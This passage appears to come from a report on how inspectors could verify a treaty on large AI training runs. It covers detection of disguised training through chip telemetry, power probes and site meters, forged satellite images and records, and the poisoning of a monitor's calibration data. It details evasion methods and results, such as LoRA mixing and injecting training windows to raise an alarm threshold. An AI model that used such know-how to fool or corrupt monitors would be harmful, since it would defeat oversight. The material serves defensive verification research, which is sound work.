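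More independent sensors would be a better defence. The water thief escaped detection because he controlled every reading that the detector used. At the data centre, an operator who falsifies the main meter would also have to fake matching changes in the power of each paused unit, the temperature of the cooling water and the load at a grid company substation, preferably one outside the host state's control. Ahmed and colleagues likewise expect that watermarking several linked controls at once would make the response harder to imitate. With these extra sensors, a challenge forces a cheating host to build and maintain an accurate live simulation of its site. This is much more work than saving a recording, but well within the means of a state that can run a large training programme.

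### Objections to the disturbance

The weekly pauses would take up about one millionth of the site's total computing, but the host could still object that they interrupt users' answers. At another site with a declared training run, pausing a few units would make all the others wait. The host might also worry that a foreign inspectorate could learn from each response how its hardware behaves under load, or that a badly timed challenge could damage equipment. Ahmed and colleagues accept that frequent changes increase power consumption and wear, and that their kind of watermark does not suit equipment that is either fully on or fully off.

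Other methods disturb the monitored system less. *Secure networked control systems against replay attacks without injecting authentication noise* (2015) looks for signs of replay in the frequency spectrum of signals sent over a noisy channel, and illustrates the method with a numerical example. *Time Constant* (2024) describes experiments on a water-treatment testbed in which the experimenters delayed a valve command by 5 or 35 seconds and looked for the delay in the sensor readings. An inspectorate could similarly choose the minute at which a large declared job starts. The operator would lose almost nothing, but would again know exactly what the meter should show.

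## Laboratory tests of data-centre telemetry against a dishonest operator

An operator who fakes one sensor's readings has to keep them consistent with the others, and physics determines much of how a data centre's readings relate. Nearly all the electricity that enters the chips leaves as heat, and training makes power, memory use and network traffic rise and fall together. In 2026 several researchers tested how well these patterns reveal training that the operator tries to disguise.

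### Readings that have to agree

Chips store almost no energy, so over any period longer than a few minutes the heat leaving the building must equal the electricity coming in. If water carries the heat away,

heat = water flow × heat capacity × temperature rise.

Water's heat capacity is about 4,190 joules per kilogram per degree. To remove 100 megawatts with a temperature rise of 10 degrees, the site has to pump

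100,000,000 ÷ (4,190 × 10) ≈ 2,400 kilograms a second,

or 2.4 tonnes. An operator who draws 100 megawatts but reports 90 must also report a rise of 9 degrees, or a tenth less water. Suppose the inspectorate has its own flow meter with a standard error of 1%, and two thermometers with errors of 0.1 degrees each. It then knows the heat to about 1.7 megawatts. That would expose a false report of 10 megawatts, but with a 5% false-alarm rate it would miss 3 megawatts almost half the time.

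The water temperature also lags behind changes in power. If the cooling loop holds 240 tonnes, the pumps replace its contents about every 100 seconds. An extra 10 megawatts would eventually warm the returning water by 1 degree, but in a well-mixed loop the rise after 100 seconds would be only 0.63 degrees. If an operator replayed old power readings, today's water temperatures would not follow them with this lag. But the lag also smooths out fast changes in power. A swing of 30 megawatts once a second would move the water temperature by only about 0.005 degrees, so monitors can use the water temperature to confirm how much power the site uses but not whether it is training.

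Like any other balance, this one helps only if the operator does not control all the instruments. None of the three main studies from 2026 tests it. In their work on covert computing, Kimpson and colleagues proposed thermal cameras, antennas and microphones beside the racks as sensors, but measured only power.

Rahman and Tajdari tested another cross-check on a small scale, comparing a desktop computer's chip readings with a wall meter's across 49 workloads that included disguised training. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than the chip reported. During four families of evasion, the gap grew to between 180 and 230 watts because the disguise kept the computer's main processor busy, and the chip's telemetry does not cover that processor. Disguises that made the chip's readings look more ordinary therefore widened the gap between those readings and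 the wall meter's.

A chip's own readings can also contradict each other. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) describes tests with imitation malware on an Nvidia L40S. One program drew 87 watts, twice the idle level, while the chip reported zero utilisation throughout. Another kept the chip at 100% utilisation but drew only 237 watts, whereas training at that utilisation drew 349. These readings were genuine, so a contradiction justifies a closer look but does not prove forgery.

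The check on network traffic is the least developed of these. Cankaya proposes network taps, which an inspectorate could use to check that traffic between the chips surges whenever their power dips, as it should during training.

### Why training leaves a rhythm

Total power doesn't reliably show what chips are doing. Training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as inference, but an operator can reduce the total by processing less text. Rahman and Tajdari also examined 286 ways of running AI models on an H100 without training them, and in 101 the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic fell in the same range as in training. A detector therefore has to use changes in the readings over time.

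Kimpson and colleagues model a training site using published measurements. In their model, computing fills 55% to 80% of each one-second cycle, and power drops by about 30% while the chips exchange results. Because the chips run in step, their power swings add up, and 100,000 chips produce 100,000 times the swing of one. If the chips fluctuated independently, as they more nearly do during inference, the combined swing would be only about 316 times that of one chip, the square root of 100,000.

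A single chip has no others to wait for. On a lone A100 drawing 370 watts, Kimpson and colleagues found that the training rhythm changed the power by only about 0.4%. Single-chip experiments have to rely more on the update step, which adjusts the weights and does not occur in inference. According to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), this step makes training stand out most. The step probably mostly moves numbers in and out of memory and does little arithmetic, so the current dips briefly and its fluctuations shift to lower frequencies.

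### Readings from the chip

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs, of which 421 were disguised training. They used nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop card to the B200, and up to eight chips at a time. In each of five rounds, they devised evasions against the current detector, then retrained it on the results. The 20 families of evasion fall into broad classes: changing how busy the chip appears, reducing memory use, imitating other programs, mixing training with inference, spreading work over several chips, and exploiting knowledge of the detector.

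A detector that had seen only undisguised work missed one family completely. Once it had trained on examples of a family, it recognised that family every time. But a state would presumably use a disguise that the inspectorate had not seen, so the more useful test leaves one family out of the training data and then tries to detect it. The average detection rate in this test was 95.2% for the 18 families designed without access to the detector's internals, and 92.2% for all 20. (Gargiulo and Kulp quote 98.2% for this test, but the current version of the paper gives that figure as the accuracy over the whole collection of runs.)

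Even 92.2% is too generous, because it weights every family equally and a cheat would pick the one hardest to detect. Detection fell below 90% for five families, to 87%, 87%, 80%, 59% and 43%. In the worst case, the operator knew how an earlier detector worked and mixed inference with LoRA, a light form of training that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Some attacks succeeded up to 94% of the time against the detector that the attackers had studied. An inspectorate would therefore want to keep its detector secret, but the host state would want to examine any foreign software running on its chips.

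The results for several chips are better and probably more relevant, since a threshold training run needs thousands of chips. The detector caught at least 99.6% of each of the four multi-chip families. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to the distinctive traffic between chips. The nine readings they used include the chip's link to its host computer but not the direct links between chips, so the detector must have picked up that traffic indirectly. All the chips were in one machine, and nobody knows whether the result would hold for a cluster of 100,000.

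An inspectorate could train such a detector on its own hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari left one chip model out of the training data, accuracy on that chip was still at least 99.4% for undisguised work. They conclude that defenders have the structural advantage. Their data support this for disguises that the defender has seen, but an inspectorate will have seen a new disguise only if it has caught somebody using it or thought of it first. The experiments also used a standard software framework, whereas a state could write its own low-level code.

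### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second, in five-second traces. The 930 honest traces cover inference and three kinds of training with 17 openly available language models, plus 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting and matrix multiplication. A random forest classified the traces as training, inference or other computing with 97% accuracy on models excluded from its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common class.

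They then recorded 680 traces of disguised training, 170 for each of four classes of evasion. The table gives the share that the detector recognised as training, with ranges across the 17 models. The figures for loss of speed come from four of those models.

| Class of evasion | Detector trained on honest work only | Detector that had seen the other three classes | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
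| None | 94–100% | 100% | None |
| Breaking up the update step | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the training | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

LoRA is again the hardest to detect. The update step took only about 1% of each of these recordings, so it hardly affected five-second averages. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that searches for the brief dip in current, which raised detection in the last row to 90–100% for the first detector and 98–100% for the second. They tuned the rule to cause no false alarms on their honest recordings, but it caused some when they tuned it on part of the recordings and tested it on the rest. They also designed the rule after seeing which disguise worked, and the operator in their experiment had no chance to respond to it.

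LoRA, the disguise that is hardest to detect, may matter least to a treaty on large training runs. It adapts an existing model using few computing resources, but it restricts what the training can change, so it would be of limited use to an operator who wanted a new and more capable model.

The inference traces in the honest recordings cover models reading prompts but not generating text, which is much of what a data centre serving users does. Kimpson later recorded text generation too, but did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. Every training trace from Gargiulo and Kulp contains at least one complete update step, whereas a real monitor might have to judge a stretch without one. More single-chip data are coming, for example from *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, which compares power patterns in several kinds of training and in inference. Single-chip data cannot show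 what thousands of chips look like together.

### One meter for the whole site

A meter on the main supply would be much easier to install than 100,000 probes, but it measures only the building's total power draw. Real power traces from whole facilities are proprietary, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated them. In their model, one large job takes 90% of the AI load and eight small training jobs share the rest. The detector has to classify the large job as training or inference.

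A real training rhythm drifts, because every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or degrade. A test that looks for one fixed frequency caught 98% of simulated runs without drift, but only 23% when the frequency typically wandered by 0.4 hertz. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a moving tone:

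1. Cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping stretches of 16 seconds.
2. For each stretch, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz.
3. Calculate L, the natural logarithm of each frequency's strength relative to the median for that stretch.
4. Find the path from stretch to stretch, one frequency in each, that gives the highest score.

The score is

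V = (sum of L along the path − total number of frequency steps moved) ÷ 36.

Subtracting the steps lowers the score when unrelated peaks are strung together. A training run scores high because one strong tone persists, even if its frequency drifts. The alarm threshold is about 0.91, and a sample trace of inference scored 0.73.

With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised runs at every level of drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, so an ordinary billing meter would be too slow.

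Kimpson and colleagues then simulated eight classes of evasion at 46 settings in total, and detection stayed at 95% or higher in 43 of them. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid more than half of the five-minute windows, and its strongest form hid 73%.

Inspectors would watch for much longer than five minutes. A 1% false-alarm rate per window would give an honest site about three alarms a day, so the windows have to be combined. For each window, Kimpson and colleagues calculate p, the probability that an honest site would score at least as high. They start a running total at 1 and multiply it each time by

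1 ÷ (2 × √p).

A typical window with p = 0.5 multiplies the total by 0.71, while a suspicious one with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 1,000. If an honest site's windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm stays below 0.1% however long the inspectors watch.

They applied this rule to 200 simulated runs for each of two forms of the disguise:

| Time watched | Caught, form needing 267% more computing | Caught, form needing 93% more computing |
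|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

The often-quoted range of 93% to 267% therefore combines figures for two different disguises, and is not a margin of uncertainty for one. The disguise with the lower figure is also harder to detect, so a cheating operator would have no reason to use the other. Monitoring for longer than a day would hardly help against it, because 25 of the 200 simulated runs would never have triggered this test. The simulation also chose each run's rhythm at random, and an operator who chose it deliberately might evade the test more often than one time in eight.

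### What hiding costs

The disguise requires extra computing because each example the chips process improves the model less, not because the chips run more slowly. Kimpson and colleagues measured this by training a language model with 30 million weights on one A100. The less demanding form of the disguise needed 93% more computing than honest training, or 81% more when they tuned the training settings separately for each run. For the more demanding form, a standard formula predicted 163% more computing but the experiment gave 267%, so neither figure is safe to carry over to models thousands of times larger.

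Gargiulo and Kulp measured losses of between 28% and 69% of training speed. At those rates, the 29-day run at the 100-megawatt site would take between 40 and 94 days, compared with 56 days using the less wasteful disguise against the site meter.

None of these computing overheads would stop a determined state. If it can't extend the run, it can accept a weaker model. With a 93% overhead, a disguised run that isn't extended produces the model that honest training would reach with about half the computing. The overheads matter more in combination with other checks, because a longer run gives inspectors more time for challenges and visits, and staff more time to report the deception.

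Energy storage between the chips and the site meter might be the cheapest way around the meter, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test it. The storage could smooth out the rhythm of power use without slowing the training, and grid operators may want such equipment anyway because large power swings cause them problems. Inspectors could respond by putting a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the racks, inspectors would need access much closer to the chips.

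### Harmless work that looks like training

The site meter detects training by a rhythm that other loads can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that do not train a model, including a scientific program with a similar cycle, inference requests that arrive at regular intervals, and a power controller that oscillates. All three versions of their detector classified each load as training in at least 97% of traces. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore applies only to sites whose honest work resembles the simulated inference, which they could not compare with measured traces because they had none.

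Real sites could produce such rhythms innocently. An operator that tests models in bulk, or reserves a group of servers for reading prompts, may repeat the same operations in step. Power management on a real A100 produced a fluctuation at 0.31 to 0.45 hertz, inside the range the detector searches. Kimpson and colleagues expect this to matter less at a large site, because the controllers of different cards would not be synchronised.

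Inspectors could record each site's harmless rhythms and ignore them, as gravitational-wave astronomers do with known interference, but an operator could then hide training by making it match one of those rhythms. Many sites would probably also be allowed some training, such as fine-tuning below the treaty's threshold. The detector would flag those runs too, and inspectors could not tell from the rhythm alone whether a run was small enough to be legal. An alarm would therefore be weak grounds for an accusation, but a good reason to ask for the job's records or re-run part of it.

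### Readings that can be forged and probes that need access

Chip telemetry provides nine kinds of reading from every chip at almost no cost, and it is the only one of the three sources that researchers have tested on many types of hardware. But the operator can forge it unless the chips have protections that do not yet exist.

An external probe avoids this, but someone has to install it, protect it and probably stay on site. The amount of data is also a problem. Probes on 100,000 chips, each taking 10 million two-byte readings a second, would produce 2 terabytes every second. Gargiulo and Kulp found that they could cut the rate to about 38,000 readings a second and still reach 95% accuracy, which would reduce the total to roughly 8 gigabytes a second. Probing a random sample of chips would be cheaper, but an operator who could see the probes would train on the unprobed chips, so the inspectorate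 would have to fit those with convincing dummy probes.

The site meter needs the least access and produces almost no data, but it has the weakest evidence because its results depend on a simulated building. The other two sources have been tried on real chips. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on many chips with an external meter, but they do not yet have the hardware.

An inspectorate could compare the power that the chips report with the power that a few probes and the site meter record. If an operator replayed old chip readings, they would then have to match the site's current total. The operator could still make them match by scheduling its real work to fit the forged readings. This is harder than only forging the readings, but it does not require touching any of the inspectorate's instruments.

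## Forged satellite images and facility records

An inspectorate can order satellite pictures of a data centre without entering the site or telling the host state. The pictures would show a new building, extra cooling units or a second power line, but not whether the chips are being used for training. Inspectors would compare the pictures with electricity bills, purchase records, maintenance logs and the operator's own photographs. A host state could forge any of these, and image and text generators have made forgery much easier.

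### How a false image could reach inspectors

Suppose inspectors suspect that the operator of the 100-megawatt site has built a second hall. The host state could submit a forged satellite image, dated last week, that shows the ground still empty. If nobody else photographed the site that week, the forgery could delay a visit.

Somebody could also publish a fake satellite image, perhaps of a huge data centre in a desert where none exists. The inspectorate can check it by ordering its own image of the same place, so it does not have to rely on the fake for any finding. The fake may still waste inspectors' time, give a guilty state an excuse to dismiss genuine images, or end up in a monitoring model's training data.

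A compromised supplier is more dangerous. Commercial imagery companies process the data from their satellites before delivering pictures, so a host state with an agent inside the company, or access to its computers, could alter a picture before delivery. Ordering its own images would not protect the inspectorate, because the company would deliver the forged picture in response.

In the nearest known case, news editors trusted a supplier that gave them AI-generated press photographs. Baig and Kietzmann (2026) describe in *Fact check* how pictures from the agency SalamPix fooled international media, including their own employer, the German broadcaster DW. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Der Spiegel, Die Zeit and the Süddeutsche Zeitung also published AI-generated images that came through an Iranian agency network.

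### Generating satellite images and detecting them

In 2021, Bo Zhao of the University of Washington and his colleagues gave an early demonstration of forged satellite images by laying the visual patterns of Beijing over a map of a real neighbourhood in Tacoma (University of Washington, *A growing problem of deepfake geography*, 2021). *Geo-DefakeHop* (2021) describes the two steps. One neural network turns a satellite image into a plain map, and another turns the map back into a satellite image. If the second network was trained on images of a different city, it adds fake buildings to the real street layout.

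Later generators give a forger more control. In *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects*, Nguyen, Hoster and colleagues (2024) tuned a publicly available image generator on 202 pictures of nuclear power plants. They also designed three fictional plants in a game engine and used the layouts to control where the generator placed each building. After collecting more than 30,000 human ratings, they concluded that people can generate authentic-looking images even of such rare objects. An operator could collect far more than 202 examples by repeatedly photographing its own data centre from the air.

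Most detection software learns from labelled real and fake images. In *Deepfake Geography*, Yerzhanuly (2025) trained two kinds of network on more than 130,000 images, and they reached 95.1% and 87.0% accuracy. But the test fakes came from the same generators as the training fakes, and the weaker network mistook some genuine pictures of deserts and cloudy seas for fakes.

Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, tested how well a detector works when the generator is new. Their 18,410 images come from six sources of real pictures and eight recent generators, and they kept some of each out of the training data. In the table, the first number is the percentage of real images the detector accepted, and the second is the percentage of fakes it caught.

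| Detector | Familiar sources and generators | New generators | New sources and new generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99 / 99 | 98 / 79 | 82 / 79 |
| DINOv3-sup | 99 / 99 | 97 / 72 | 93 / 72 |
| Co-Spy | 90 / 100 | 89 / 83 | 54 / 83 |
| SimLBR | 93 / 95 | 92 / 78 | 79 / 78 |
| UnivFD | 55 / 75 | 55 / 72 | 68 / 72 |

AIDE and DINOv3-sup score almost perfectly in the first column but miss roughly a fifth to a quarter of the fakes from new generators. Detectors can also mistake real images from new sources for fakes. If an inspectorate ran AIDE on 1,000 images from an unfamiliar satellite, and one was fake, the rates in the last column imply that it would flag about 180 genuine images and have a 21% chance of missing the fake.

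Collecting more fakes of the same kind would not fix this. Detectors trained on an older set of a million images averaged 63% accuracy on other collections, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on Arndt and colleagues' collection, which is more varied but only about 2% as large, averaged 71%. The survey *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) describes the same weakness in detectors for ordinary pictures, which do not become reliable on other families of generators after retraining on one.

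A host state would probably remove the second hall from a real image rather than generate a whole new one. Arndt and colleagues also tested software that marks altered pixels, scoring it from 0 to 1 on how well the marked area matches the altered one. A program trained on an earlier collection of edited images scored 0.95 on edits from that collection and 0.27 on theirs. Training on their own collection raised the second score to 0.80, but the program still had trouble with objects copied from elsewhere in the same image. Covering a new cooling unit with a patch of the neighbouring roof would be that kind of edit.

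People are not obviously better at spotting generated images, though the available tests used ordinary pictures rather than satellite images. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people on a selection of difficult cases, and they averaged 54% correct. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that 30 minutes of training made US government intelligence analysts somewhat better at telling real images from generated ones. An analyst who has followed one site for years might do better than either group, but neither experiment tested that.

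### The satellite images of flight MH17

A Buk missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Four days later, Russia's defence ministry published satellite images that appeared to incriminate Ukraine. One, dated 14 July, showed a Buk launcher at a Ukrainian base, and another, dated 17 July, showed the base without the launcher.

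The investigative group Bellingcat used readers' donations to buy a picture of the base that the American company DigitalGlobe had taken at 11:08 local time on 17 July. The ministry had labelled its own picture 11:32 without giving a time zone, so the claimed time was either 24 minutes later or, if the label meant Moscow time, 36 minutes earlier. Bellingcat's *Comparison of Digital Globe 17 July Satellite Imagery* (2015) reports that the launcher was still there in the purchased picture. Parked vehicles were in different places, and plough marks were missing in a neighbouring field. The ministry's images also showed worn patches of grass that matched a Google Earth image from 30 May but had disappeared by 2 July.

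Bellingcat concluded that the ministry's pictures were more than a month old. This is unlikely to have been an honest mistake, because the ministry had responded to earlier criticism by insisting that the dates were accurate. It was a replay that passed off old photographs, rather than old sensor readings, as current. Software that detects AI-generated images would not have caught a real picture with a false date.

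The evidence that somebody also edited the images is more technical. Malay Mail (2016) reported that forensic software had found a cloud in one image with a different compression history. According to KHPG, a Ukrainian human rights group, Bellingcat's founder said the edits included added clouds and launchers. Bellingcat's earlier report, *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defence* (2015), relied partly on differences in compression error. Some specialists criticised this method because ordinary processing can produce similar differences. The comparison with the purchased picture is stronger evidence, and anyone can repeat it.

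The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) records the judges saying that material from the Russian authorities had "repeatedly turned out to be forged or revealed clear signs of tampering". They did not single out the satellite images. *The court in the case of the MH17 crash rejects Russia's version*, published by the campaigning website Promote Ukraine, adds that Russia never supplied the original files. A treaty could require states to submit the original data with every image.

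### Generated images in the 2026 Iran war

AI-generated satellite images spread widely during the war between the United States, Israel and Iran in 2026. The Australian news agency AAP examined two pictures that supposedly showed Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, before and after a radar there was destroyed. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* traced the first to a Google Maps view of a naval base in Bahrain. The second appeared to be an AI-altered version of the first, with buildings that the "before" picture lacked. Google's detection tool also found a digital watermark that the company's image generators add.

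The pictures were fake, but Al Jazeera had reported that two missiles did hit Al Udeid. Similarly, an inspectorate that exposed a fake picture of a secret data centre would still need to check whether the data centre existed.

Many of the wartime fakes were careless. NDTV's *AI-Generated Fake Satellite Images Fuel Misinformation In US-Iran War* mentions odd angles, blurred details and, in one image, gibberish coordinates. A state preparing evidence for inspectors would take more care and choose a generator that leaves no watermark.

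Independent images were again the best way to expose fakes. When images appeared online showing the airport terminal in Niamey, Niger, on fire, the satellite company Vantor used its own imagery to help confirm that they were fake, according to Dawn's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*. Independent images may not always be available in time. The Decoder reports that during the Iran war Planet Labs, another supplier, lengthened its delay on images of the region from four days to two weeks. Two weeks is almost half of a 29-day training run, so an inspectorate would want a contract that guaranteed access during a crisis.

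### Sun, orbit and weather

Inspectors can also compare an image with facts about the time and place at which the satellite supposedly took it. A building's shadow depends on its height and on the sun's elevation, its angle above the horizon:

shadow length = height ÷ tan(elevation).

The elevation follows from

sin(elevation) = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle).

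Declination is the latitude where the sun is directly overhead at noon that day, and the hour angle is 15° for every hour before or after solar noon.

Suppose the site is at 40° north and has a hall 20 metres high on flat ground. The host state submits an image and says a satellite took it at 10:30 solar time on 1 November. The satellite actually took it at the same solar time on 1 August, before construction of the second hall began. The hour angle is 22.5° on both dates.

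- On 1 November the declination is about −14.4°, so the elevation is 31.7° and the shadow is 20 ÷ tan(31.7°) = 32 metres long.
- On 1 August the declination is about 18°, so the elevation is 60.7° and the shadow is 20 ÷ tan(60.7°) = 11 metres long.

In a picture with half-metre pixels, the shadow would be about 42 pixels too short. Around 1 November the shadow grows by about 0.4 metres a day, so inspectors who can measure it to within a metre can date the picture to within about three days. But the sun returns to the same height around 10 February, and again on 1 November the next year. A picture exactly one year old would pass this test, and inspectors would have to look at plants, parked vehicles and building work, as Bellingcat did.

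Orbits provide another check. A typical imaging satellite circles the Earth in about 97 minutes, so the point beneath it moves at roughly 40,000 ÷ 97 = 410 kilometres a minute. If the host state names the satellite but gets the time wrong by ten minutes, the satellite would have been more than 4,000 kilometres away. This is easy to calculate because trackers publish the orbits of most satellites, but a forger can use the same data to look up a suitable time.

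Weather satellites record cloud cover many times a day, so a clear image dated to an overcast morning would be suspicious. Snow on the ground and the direction of steam from cooling towers can also contradict a false date. In the MH17 case, the Dutch meteorological institute verified when a witness had photographed the missile's smoke trail.

These checks catch false dates and badly invented scenes, but they would not catch a host state that took a real image from the correct morning and carefully removed the second hall and its shadow. The sun angle, satellite position and cloud cover would still be correct because the rest of the image is real.

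A second company's picture could reveal the edit to the first, unless the host state could alter both. If the state had a 5% chance of compromising each company, and these chances were independent, it would have a 0.25% chance of compromising both. Companies that share ground stations or answer to the same government are not independent, so the inspectorate should buy from companies in different countries and keep each from knowing what it has ordered from the other. A roof or tarpaulin over the building work would still hide it from both companies' satellites.

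### Bills, purchases and maintenance logs

Inspectors can check a document against the records of the other party to the transaction, much as they can check a satellite image against one from a second satellite. A site that draws 100 megawatts uses about 73,000 megawatt-hours in a 730-hour month. An operator that admits to only 90 megawatts needs a bill showing 65,700 megawatt-hours. It can easily forge one, but the utility's copy will differ, so inspectors should get the bill from the utility.

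Forged records are a familiar problem for financial auditors. The German payments company Wirecard had documents showing €1.9 billion in accounts at two Philippine banks. When asked, the banks said the documents were false, and Wirecard collapsed in 2020 over the missing money.

The host state could order a domestic utility to lie as well. The utility would then have to account for the missing electricity, perhaps as grid losses. In a grid that carries 2,000 megawatts and normally loses 5%, hiding 10 megawatts would raise the apparent losses to 5.5%, which might go unnoticed. Hiding an entire 100-megawatt site would raise them to 10%. The utility's accounts are therefore more useful for finding an undeclared data centre than for detecting a small understatement at a declared one.

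Foreign suppliers' sales records are harder to falsify, as in the Iraqi growth-media case, though a chain of resellers can obscure where the chips went. Orders for replacement parts can also help reveal undeclared chips. If an operator has 100,000 chips and 0.5% need replacing each month, it will order about 6,000 replacements a year. If it declares only 90,000 chips, inspectors would expect 5,400 orders, give or take about 73 by chance. The extra 600 would suggest undeclared chips only if inspectors knew the failure rate well, because a monthly rate of 0.56% would also account for them.

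Forging one invoice has never been difficult, but forging thousands of documents with consistent dates, serial numbers and names used to take much more work. An operator with 6,000 replacements a year needs 6,000 maintenance entries, perhaps with photographs, and a language model and an image generator could quickly produce a plausible set. Inspectors should no longer treat the volume, detail or natural style of records as evidence that they are genuine. They cannot rely on instinct either. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, cites a large cross-country experiment in which people often did no better than chance at recognising AI-generated images, audio and text. Submitted documents may also contain text meant to influence a language model that reads them.

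Fake images and records are now easy to generate, which weakens one argument from the MH17 judgment. The court called it "inconceivable" that anyone could have fabricated so much evidence, of so many types, so quickly and consistently without leaving a trace. That argument remains strong for evidence as varied as the court's, which included photographs by different people, intercepted calls, phone-mast data and metal from the victims' bodies. It is much weaker for records that a single operator had months to prepare.

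Photographs from inside the building can also be forged. Inspectors could ask the operator to photograph a particular rack within minutes, next to a card showing a random number. This would rule out an unedited old photograph, but software could add the number to an old one almost immediately. If the rack matters, inspectors should see it in person or use their own camera.

### What a signed photograph leaves open

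The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for recording where a picture came from. Camera makers and software companies have adopted it. A compliant camera attaches a signed record to each picture. The record contains a hash of the image and usually the time and the type of device. Editing software can add an entry for each change.

Like a signed sensor reading, the record does not prove that the scene was real or that the camera's clock was right. The signing system can also have flaws. In 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras sign a picture it had not taken. A missing record proves little, because many websites and programs strip such data from ordinary pictures. A treaty could remove that ambiguity by rejecting any inspection photograph that lacks a record.

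Signing would be most useful against a compromised imagery supplier. If the satellite signed its raw data before transmission, an agent at the ground station could not alter it without detection. But companies correct, sharpen and combine raw data before delivery, and the satellite's signature does not cover the finished picture. The inspectorate would have to obtain the signed raw data and process it itself, or repeat the company's processing on a random sample and compare the results. It would also have to trust whoever built the satellite and installed its signing key.

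## Experiments on corrupting a monitor's training data

A forged image or a replayed sensor reading can mislead inspectors when they look at it, and can also corrupt a monitoring model if they later train the model on it. Data poisoning means altering a model's training data so that the model later makes errors. In experiments, researchers have poisoned spam filters, network alarms, image classifiers and language models, and Kimpson has poisoned a monitor for AI chips.

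### What a poisoner might want

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, sort poisoning attacks by their aim:

- Indiscriminate poisoning makes the model worse at everything.
- Targeted poisoning makes the model misjudge particular inputs, such as the power readings of one kind of training run, while the rest of its work stays accurate.
- Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger, a pattern that the attacker picked in advance. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally.

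*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses a typical set-up for backdoor tests. The experimenters stamped a white 3×3-pixel square onto 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and gave all the stamped images the same label. They then tested each model on both clean and stamped images, because an inspector who used only clean images could miss the backdoor.

A state that wanted to hide a training run would choose a blind spot or a backdoor, since general degradation is easy to notice. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Cinà and colleagues cite as a real case of poisoning, learned offensive statements from its users and repeated them in public. Degradation could still suit a state that wanted inspectors to stop using the monitor, because they would probably switch it off if it raised constant false alarms.

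### Kimpson's monitor with clean recordings

Kimpson's experiment on a single H200 is the closest to a treaty monitor. He used most of his 23.4 hours of recordings for testing and about an hour and a half as the monitor's reference data. The model learned what declared work looks like from 680 five-second windows (57 minutes) of generating text, reading prompts and idling. He used another 340 windows (28 minutes) of generating text and idling to set the alarm threshold.

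The model is an isolation forest, a set of 500 decision trees that split the windows at random values of 25 measurements of how the current fluctuates, not its size. Isolating an unusual window takes fewer splits than isolating a typical one, so the number of splits is used to score how much a window differs from the declared work. The threshold is 0.629, the score that 5% of the 340 windows exceeded.

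Kimpson hid training in five ways, which included alternating it with inference, running both on the chip at once and varying the timing of the steps. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows for every disguise. The shortest of the 188 episodes that it caught between spells of inference lasted about five seconds, and the median delay before an alarm was three seconds. (In 47 of these episodes an alarm was already on when the training began, and Kimpson counted them as caught.)

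The margin was thin, though, with declared windows scoring between 0.39 and 0.68 and undeclared ones between 0.66 and 0.71. In the hidden run that came closest to declared work, training and inference shared the chip and neither paused for the other.

### Loud and silent failures

Kimpson calls a failure loud when the monitor raises alarms on declared work, so inspectors can see that something is wrong. A failure is silent when the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work. The monitor that was in alarm for nearly all of the chip's idle time failed loudly, because idling was missing from both parts of its reference data.

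A slightly different honest mistake can make the monitor fail silently. If inspectors leave idling out of the windows that train the model but include it in the windows that set the threshold, the model gives idling high scores, which raise the threshold. In Kimpson's test, the threshold rose to 0.786, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

An operator can deliberately produce a silent failure by training while the inspectors record. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to the 340 windows that set the threshold. The added windows score higher than almost all declared work, and they make up 5% of the new total of 358. Since the threshold is the score that the top 5% exceed, it rose to about the lowest score among the added windows. Detection of the closest hidden run fell from 100% to zero, and alarms on declared work became rarer.

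An inspectorate that sets a stricter limit on false alarms to spare honest hosts also makes this attack easier. With the limit at 1% instead of 5%, as few as four windows were enough, or 20 seconds of training. With the limit at 10%, the attack took 38 windows.

The operator can also corrupt the part of the reference data that the model learns from. After Kimpson added 50 windows of training to that part, making up 7% of the examples, the monitor flagged no ordinary full training but still caught every window of LoRA. The closest hidden run was much harder to conceal. Its detection rate was still 35% after 500 added windows and reached zero only at 1,000, when training made up 60% of the examples.

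### Why an easy control passes

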